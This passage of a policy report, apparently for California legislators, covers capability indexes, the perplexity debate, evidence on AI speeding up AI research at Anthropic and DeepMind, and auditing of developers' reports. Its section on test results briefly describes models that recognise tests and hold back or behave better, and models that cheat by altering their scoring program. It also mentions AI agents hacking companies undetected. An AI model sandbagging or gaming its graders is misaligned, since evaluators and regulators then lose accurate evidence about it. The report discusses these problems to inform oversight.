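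Ho and colleagues did this for all 1,324 available scores at once, using software to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing them. Only differences between capabilities and difficulties have meaning, so they had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model's capability is uncertain when it shares so few benchmarks with other models.

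On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's improvement is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues did not use task lengths to calculate the scores, but the scores still match METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. It finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

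A state could use an index to watch for the next acceleration, but it would get many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and usually detected it within two or three months. When they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. If real accelerations are rare, most alarms will therefore be false. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate.

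The choice of tests also affects the index. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. Two models with the same score can therefore have quite different abilities, which is another reason to publish the component scores alongside any total.

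A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index. The index may still be right about which models are better, but its numbers have no natural meaning, so a legislator can't tell from a score of 154 whether a model could do a clerk's job.

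Developers can also build private versions, as Anthropic did by adapting Epoch AI's method and adding many internal tests. According to an online reference entry, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few results link the two sets. If a law requires a "capability index" without specifying the tests, every company could report on a different scale.

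The method has produced less certain results for computing. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used. There is good evidence that computing needs are falling, but a drafter shouldn't write the sixfold figure into a formula that lowers a legal threshold.

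### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. They run the model on text it has never seen and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next.

Suppose those probabilities are 50%, 25% and 80% for three tokens. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average of these, 0.77, is called the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better prediction. The two always rise and fall together, and people in the current debate often use the names interchangeably.

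In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

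These differences look small, but the recent ones came quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

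Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two other measures, ECI and METR's own index, MCI, have stayed on trend. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they turn extra output, such as longer reasoning, into better answers. A model might then become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that allow long answers. METR calls this a hypothesis, and the research note presenting it had less review than METR's usual reports.

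In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the break in OpenAI's figures. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, OpenAI was partly catching up and the rapid fall may not last, but nobody has settled this. OpenAI's losses show a sevenfold acceleration that does not appear in ECI, which is a strong reason for a legislature to require more than one indicator.

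### The dispute over limits

OpenAI wants to use perplexity to set limits on AI as well as to report progress. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with Pachocki's perplexity measure as the suggested way to set them. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

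Perplexity records progress that a training compute threshold misses. When developers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model, its loss falls even if its compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Perplexity also gives early notice, because a developer can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be before the later training begins.

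Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out his figures, which compare each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal index:

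| Model | Approximate loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index because its later training trained it to reason. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss (prediction error) of the four OpenAI models but scores well below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

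Kaplan also says that developers can change the number by changing the mix of training or the format of the test. Differences in how models divide text into tokens could also mislead. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second looks much better only because it uses more tokens. A common measure would have to use the same text for every model and divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, not tokens.

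His remaining objection is that a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how much progress could continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models with published weights, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it might not apply, especially if a cap forced companies to put all their effort into other methods.

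Both sides have a commercial interest in which measure becomes standard, but Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against making perplexity the only basis for a limit. They are a much weaker argument against including it as one indicator in a report. Companies that must report the loss can still lower it, so the duty gives them little reason to shift their work to reinforcement learning. Readers could also compare the loss with capability scores. If the scores rise quickly while the loss barely moves, the gains are probably coming from later training or from more computing at the time of use.

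### Why one model can get several scores

Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading result if its questions leak, which happens when people post them online and developers collect the pages as training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a tenth of the questions have leaked and it has memorized those answers. It will score 64%, and on a mature benchmark those four extra points are enough to make it look like a new generation of model. METR keeps many of its tasks private for this reason. A state can check for leaks by writing new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether models score lower on them.

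A model's score also depends on the tester's effort. A model may fail a task because nobody gave it a suitable tool or because the software around it crashed. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small practice set, chooses the surrounding software and fixes spurious failures. Testers call this elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak, and a company that would gain new duties from a high score has little reason to do it well. A report should describe the tools and the preparation, no matter who runs the test.

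The amount of computing allowed during a test can change the result as much as switching to a new model. Developers can let a model reason for longer or make several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and can recognize a correct answer, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of finding one. METR checks whether the models it tests had enough tokens to finish their work. A statute could ask for results at a fixed amount of computing, so that models can be compared, and at the largest amount the company uses in its own research, to show what the company can do.

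Some models also recognize tests. An artificial file name or an unusually tidy problem may be enough for a model to infer that nobody will use its work. It might then hold back in a test of dangerous abilities, leading the tester to report too low a score, or behave better in a test of good conduct than it would in ordinary use. Testers can partly guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests with material from real work. A large difference between the two sets of results suggests that the model is reacting to the test.

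Models can also cheat, for example by altering the program that scores them instead of solving the problem. METR uses software and human reviewers to search its records for cheating, and corrects the scores. An agency that accepted automatic scores without reading any of the attempts could mistake skill at cheating for progress in engineering.

The hardest error to correct arises because outsiders usually test only released models. If horizons double every 89 days and a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, the internal model's horizon would be about four times as long, or 33 hours when the public model's is 8 hours. The actual gap varies between companies, and none has to disclose it. Better tests can't reveal the gap unless the company also reports scores for its internal models.

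## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Developers' unreleased models matter to a legislature partly because they help to build the next ones. If they speed up research, a reporting schedule that suited the old pace becomes too slow. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, notes that, according to some economic models, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months. If research went twice as fast, an annual report would cover what used to be two years of progress, and at twelve times the old pace, a monthly report would cover what used to be a year of progress.

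The leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter. The statement's supporters, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, say it is hard to predict how much automation would accelerate progress. California's legislators want figures on this, and SB 27 would have the largest developers survey their employees.

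A legislature needs to know how AI affects the speed of the whole research process, and figures on how much researchers use AI won't be enough to show that. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports two views of the growing use of AI in research from an expert workshop in July 2025. Some observers see it as evidence that full automation is on the way, and others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups would expect AI to write more code every year, so a rising share of AI-written code can't show which of them is right.

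### Six possible measures

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Software records which changes came from a model | Trivial code counts as much as important code |
| Share of code changes that need a human | Records of who wrote, corrected or approved each change | A quick correction counts as much as a day's work |
| Employees' estimates of the speed-up | Surveys | People misjudge how long the work would have taken |
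| Controlled trial | Randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, and time them | Slow, and hard to run once everyone relies on AI |
| Share of computing spent on research | Logs of the jobs on the company's chips | Measures effort, not results |
| Rate of capability gain | Repeated tests of successive models, including unreleased ones | Takes months and doesn't identify the cause |

The rate of capability gain is the measure closest to what a legislature wants to know. Two assessments in late 2026 used this measure and reached different conclusions about two companies.

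### Inside Anthropic

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Anthropic also gave METR an unusual amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, the computing used for each kind of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

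METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

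METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with an earlier period that was already fast, since it included the 2024 acceleration that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. METR similarly limits its claim to "well-specified tasks."

Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its latest Haiku model, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

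Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration isn't real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

A company can progress faster because it bought more chips, hired more people or had a good idea, so faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, this would mean that AI added 0.8 units and that the company would have reached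 about 1.2 without it.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The guess is still the best available for any company, because the people who made it had seen Anthropic's internal data and did not work there. Outside forecasts had been much lower. Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

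### Inside Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind assessed itself and reached a different conclusion. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing and organizational investment.

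The 88% figure is compatible with METR's finding, though the two seem to conflict, because a share of changes doesn't measure time. Suppose engineers at two companies used to spend five hours on every change. At the first company, 88% of changes still need a person, but each of those now takes half an hour, so the average is 0.44 hours per change. At the second, only 30% of changes need a person, but each of those still takes five hours, so the average is 1.5 hours. The second company has saved its engineers less time per change, even though far fewer of its changes need a person.

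The two companies' capability indexes are a fairer comparison, since both show how quickly models improved. They do disagree, but several differences could account for some of the gap:

- Each company chose its own tests, so a doubling on one index may not be a doubling on the other.
- An outside evaluator studied Anthropic, while DeepMind studied itself.
- DeepMind had one recent model above its trend, and one model can't show whether the trend has changed or the model is an exception.
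- "No significant acceleration" could cover a modest one. A speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 times would be hard to see in a year of scores, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 at Anthropic.

Anthropic's research probably has accelerated more than DeepMind's, but perhaps by less than "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" suggest.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, a much weaker meaning than full automation. It also connects the effect to a faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster if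 each new model is a smaller step. Kavukcuoglu's remark therefore need not contradict the October report, though DeepMind's research may also have sped up since then. A legislature that had received both statements without comparable figures could not tell which explanation was right.

### What employees believe

Surveys are the cheapest way to find out whether AI speeds up research, but people can badly misjudge how much it speeds up their own work. The best-known evidence is METR's trial from early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

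That slowdown is out of date, because the tools were far weaker than today's. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, newer models appeared to speed developers up, but the trial design no longer worked well. Developers who depend on AI are reluctant to take part, or to offer tasks they might have to do without it, so the remaining tasks tend to be those where AI helps least. Some developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

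Nobody knows how far off people's estimates of the speed-up from current tools are, or even whether they are too high or too low. An engineer who has used AI for all their work over the past year may have forgotten how slow the work was without it, and so underestimate the speed-up. If employees report a twofold speed-up in March and a threefold one in September, the change could reflect better models, higher expectations or different people answering.

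Anthropic's survey shows how much design matters. The company used it in a February 2026 risk report to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence of this, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company had other non-public evidence, including tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

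If all 20 people in a random sample say that AI can't yet do their job, up to 14% of the whole staff could still disagree, at a 95% confidence level. With 100 people, the limit falls to about 3%. METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options and better framing. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning, since research could speed up considerably before AI automates all of it.

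### From faster coding to faster research

Companies can count code far more easily than they can time research, so figures on coding are common, but they can greatly overstate AI's effect on the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

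Some of the extra code may be poor. When METR ran an AI agent on a few tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review (METR, 2025). Newer models do better, but any count of code can still include changes that pass the tests and later have to be rewritten by a person, which save little time.

The larger reason is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four weeks of coding and six of choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding five times faster, it takes 0.8 weeks, and the project takes 6.8 weeks instead of ten. The whole project is only about 1.5 times faster. In general:

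overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 5 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |

The last column shows that even instant coding would make the ten-week project at most 1.7 times faster, because the other six weeks of work remain. By the same formula, a 2.8-fold increase in code would lead to a 1.3-fold increase in releases if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The comparison is rough, since those figures measure activity rather than speed, but it suggests that an ordinary bottleneck could explain the gap between code and releases.

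The formula assumes that people keep working in the same way, and they often don't. If writing code takes almost no effort, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Some of the coding then replaces other work, and the limit on the speedup rises. But the extra tests may also find few good ideas, in which case the extra code adds little.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has applied similar reasoning in reverse, using Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers. If half of the original work is not coding, and nothing can replace or speed up that half, useful code output can at most double. A much larger rise would mean that AI is also helping with the other half, that code is replacing some of it, or that much of the code is of little use. A code count therefore needs a good deal of interpretation before it is evidence about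 research, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Why one company can report a speed-up of 2 and of 12

In a survey question, "speed-up" can refer to a person's coding, all of a researcher's work, the discovery of better methods, or the progress of the models, and the numbers for these differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

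Cotra starts from the premise that models improve both because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

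Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

discoveries = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computing, doubling discoveries would require four times as much labor, and tripling them would require nine times as much. Cotra then adjusts upward to about ten, because a lab that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models.

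The match is interesting, but it is weak confirmation because it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing matter equally. If the exponents are 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for computing, instead of 0.5 for each, tripling discoveries takes about five times the labor. If they are reversed, it takes about 39 times the labor. The staff figure is also self-reported, with all the problems that METR's trial exposed.

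The bottleneck formula gives another way to test the estimate. Researchers can become ten times faster overall only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up originally took at most 10% of their time. AI would have to greatly speed up nearly all of their work, including thinking about results, talking to colleagues and making decisions as well as coding. That seems hard to believe, but a company could check it by asking researchers how they spent last week. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

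A statute should therefore specify which kind of "uplift" developers must report. For the same year, a developer could honestly report a twelvefold effect on researchers' work or a twofold effect on model progress. Only the effect on model progress indicates how soon the next generation of models will arrive.

### Figures that a state could require in a common form

The rate of capability gain should be the main figure. Each quarter, developers could report how the most capable model in use anywhere in the company, released or not, scored on tests chosen by an agency. The agency would then calculate every company's rate in the same way, removing the largest obstacle to comparing Anthropic with DeepMind.

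This figure takes time to show a change in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and individual models land up to 3 points above or below the trend. If progress doubles, the index rises by an extra 2.5 points in the first quarter, which nobody could distinguish from the effect of an unusually good model. After a year, the extra 10 points would be obvious. The legislature therefore also needs figures that respond sooner, even if they are less closely tied to the result.

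One possible measure is the amount of human work behind code changes. A law could require developers to report what share of changes to their research code a person wrote or steered, what share a person only approved, and what share no person reviewed. These shares don't show how much time people spent, so developers should also record the human minutes spent on a random sample of changes. With a sample of 200 changes a quarter, a reported share of 88% would be accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a real shift over a year. The categories would need careful definitions, but companies already have most of the necessary records.

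Computing logs can also show automation directly if their categories are specific enough. Lifland and colleagues explain that SB 27's cap on research computing counts training, experiments and running AI agents together. Reporting the three separately would show whether agents are taking on more of the research. If computing for agents grew from 5% to 25% of the research total while the number of researchers stayed the same, AI would probably be doing much more of the work, though not necessarily well.

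Surveys are worth keeping as a supplement because they are the only one of these measures that covers judgment, planning and other work that leaves few records. Every company should ask the same questions and publish how many people it asked and how many answered. Questions about a specific recent task would be better than questions about AI in general. They could cover how long the task took, what the AI did, and how long a similar task took before. Controlled trials are too slow and awkward for a quarterly report. A company could still learn something by giving a new internal model to a random half of its teams two weeks before the rest and comparing the two groups' results, but that would delay useful work and might be hard to justify as a legal requirement.

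A legislature can leave out the share of code written by AI. DeepMind found no significant acceleration even after AI was writing more than half of its code, so this share could approach 100% without indicating much about the pace of research.

Developers should also give a central estimate and a range for any speed-up they calculate, not only say whether it is above or below some level. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the report. The public statement was defensible, but readers could hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. This mattered because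 Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as important, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

A mandatory form is less suited to asking how much of an acceleration AI caused. METR's 80% was a guess by people with eleven weeks of access, and a developer required to produce such a number could fairly object that the state was demanding an opinion. The developer can supply the scores, computing totals, staff numbers and records of human work, and an agency or outside evaluator can judge how much AI contributed.

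## Checking that the reports are true

A developer that reports on its own AI progress runs the tests, keeps the logs and writes the report. It can distort the account at any of these stages, and someone who has only the report can't tell. Even an honest report can be wrong, because a developer can't report what it doesn't know about. In 2026, AI agents hacked other companies for months before anyone noticed.

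SB 53 does little to help check that reports are true. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the law a good first step but says it "lacks a verification mechanism" to ensure that companies keep their commitments. The legislature had planned outside audits starting in 2030 but dropped them. It has since passed two laws on AI auditors, and the December bills would add more checks.

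Each check suits some errors better than others. The table gives a rough judgment, assuming that auditors and evaluators can see the company's records.

| What is wrong with the report | Periodic audit | Evaluator inside the company | Employees | Data on chips and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out some of the company's computing | Perhaps | Probably | Sometimes | Yes, if the amount is large |
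| It labels research as customer service | Yes, by sampling jobs | Yes | Yes, if they work on it | No |
| It omits the best internal model | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | No |
| The company tested its model half-heartedly | Only by repeating the tests | Probably | Sometimes | No |
| It counts computing in a flattering way | Only if the law fixes the method | Only if the law fixes the method | Rarely | No |

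### Certified verifiers and registered auditors

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a process for certifying independent verification organizations. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, but Newsom's executive order moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027. Applicants must show their qualifications and name the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

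The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. It gives developers a mild incentive to do so, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That incentive hardly applies to progress reports, since a wrong figure for research computing is unlikely to injure anyone who could sue. Another statute has to require developers to hire a verifier, as SB 27 would.

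SB 813 also defines verifiers by their skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. Checking how a company divides its computing is closer to accounting. A team that is good at testing whether a model can help make a pathogen may be poor at tracing 50,000 computing jobs through a database, so the agency could certify verifiers for particular kinds of work.

Each verifier will report to the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its certification. These reports must cover the verifier's methods, governance and funding, but not what it found at any developer. A reporting law should therefore specify separately who receives the findings.

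The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering. The Governor of California has told the agency to have it ready by 1 December 2027. A covered audit examines the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so the term would probably include a required check of a progress report. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the act. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

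Citizen Portal reports that at a legislative hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards. She warned that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't function without audited financial statements. His comparison partly supports Bennett's point, since financial auditors can check a company's accounts only because accounting rules already define revenue and profit. SB 813's criteria should arrive before the registry opens, but they will only describe a competent auditor, so the reporting law itself has to define "research computing".

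### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which it defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That threshold is a tenth of SB 27's, so AB 1 would probably cover more companies. The bill would also extend the state's rules to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

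An evaluator who works on site can notice things a visiting auditor would miss. Suppose a company starts using a new internal model in March and replaces it in May. An auditor who arrives in June depends on the records the company kept, while an on-site evaluator could have tested the model in March and asked the engineers what they were using it for.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 says the state would assign the evaluators, but it doesn't say who would pay them or which systems they could access. Whether the arrangement works will depend largely on these details. To check a progress report, an evaluator needs to read the job logs, see a list of every model in internal use, choose which tests to repeat, and question staff without a manager present. The evaluator doesn't need a copy of any model's weights.

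When the state assigns evaluators, a developer can't choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. An evaluator may still grow too sympathetic to the developer after working with the same engineers for a year. Federal regulators station examiners inside large banks, and critics have accused some of these examiners of becoming too deferential. Rotating evaluators between companies reduces this danger, though each new evaluator has to spend weeks learning how the company works.

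Under AB 1, OES could also order a developer to disclose information relevant to a critical safety incident. This power would help after an accident, but OES probably couldn't use it to check an ordinary monthly report.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic provides evidence about giving outside reviewers access inside a developer. In 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and then assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other unpublished data. In the public version, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two, but didn't disclose how close its private estimate was to two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

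The public statement wasn't false, so a penalty for false statements would not have applied to it. Only someone who had read both versions could see how much the public one left out. METR, which had read both, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Outside review can also improve public reports. After criticizing Anthropic's February report, METR published an updated review in May and said it expected the company to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

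But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than the figures behind it. If the company had left a model out of the data, METR might have learned of it only in an interview, if at all. There is no sign that this happened, but a legal duty also has to work for less cooperative companies. METR also published its verdict on the July models almost four months later, which is a long delay if the pace of research has doubled.

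### When the evidence is redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

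Readers of the public version know what METR concluded and roughly what kinds of evidence it used, but they can't repeat the analysis. Another researcher might have interpreted the same ambiguous evidence differently, and if METR made a mistake in that part of its work, nobody outside the two organizations is likely to find it.

Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping rivals, is believable because an account of why research sped up may show other companies how to speed up theirs. For the same reason, redaction will be heaviest in the parts a legislature most wants to read.

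A state can let some people see the evidence while keeping it from the developer's rivals. The evaluator could give the full report to OES and a few cleared legislative staff, and publish a redacted version. If the developer and the evaluator disagreed about a redaction, the agency would decide. A second evaluator could read the full text and state publicly whether the conclusions follow from it. The law should also protect the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions and list what is missing, as METR did. Without that list, readers could easily mistake a conclusion based on hidden data for one based on the published charts.

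### SB 27's late start

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says SB 27's monthly reports are subject to independent verification, but according to Lifland and colleagues, the bill would not require this until 1 October 2028, 18 months after its cap on research computing is due to start. Until then, OES would have no power to audit the reports. Even if reporting began only in January 2028, five companies would file about 45 reports before anyone had to check one. Lifland and his colleagues object more strongly because their median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human researchers all fall in 2027.

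The delay made some sense under the original timetable, because the state might not have had a certified verifier before 2028. The executive order's earlier deadlines weaken that argument, though qualified organizations might not apply by the summer even if the criteria are posted in May 2027. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor could change the order.

A drafter could keep the October 2028 date and still make the early reports more trustworthy by requiring developers to preserve their job logs from the first month and letting the verifiers examine any earlier report. A company that understated its research in February 2028 would then know that the verifiers might check the figure eight months later. Giving OES the power to demand records would also help, even if it used that power only when a figure looked odd.

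### Honest figures that mislead

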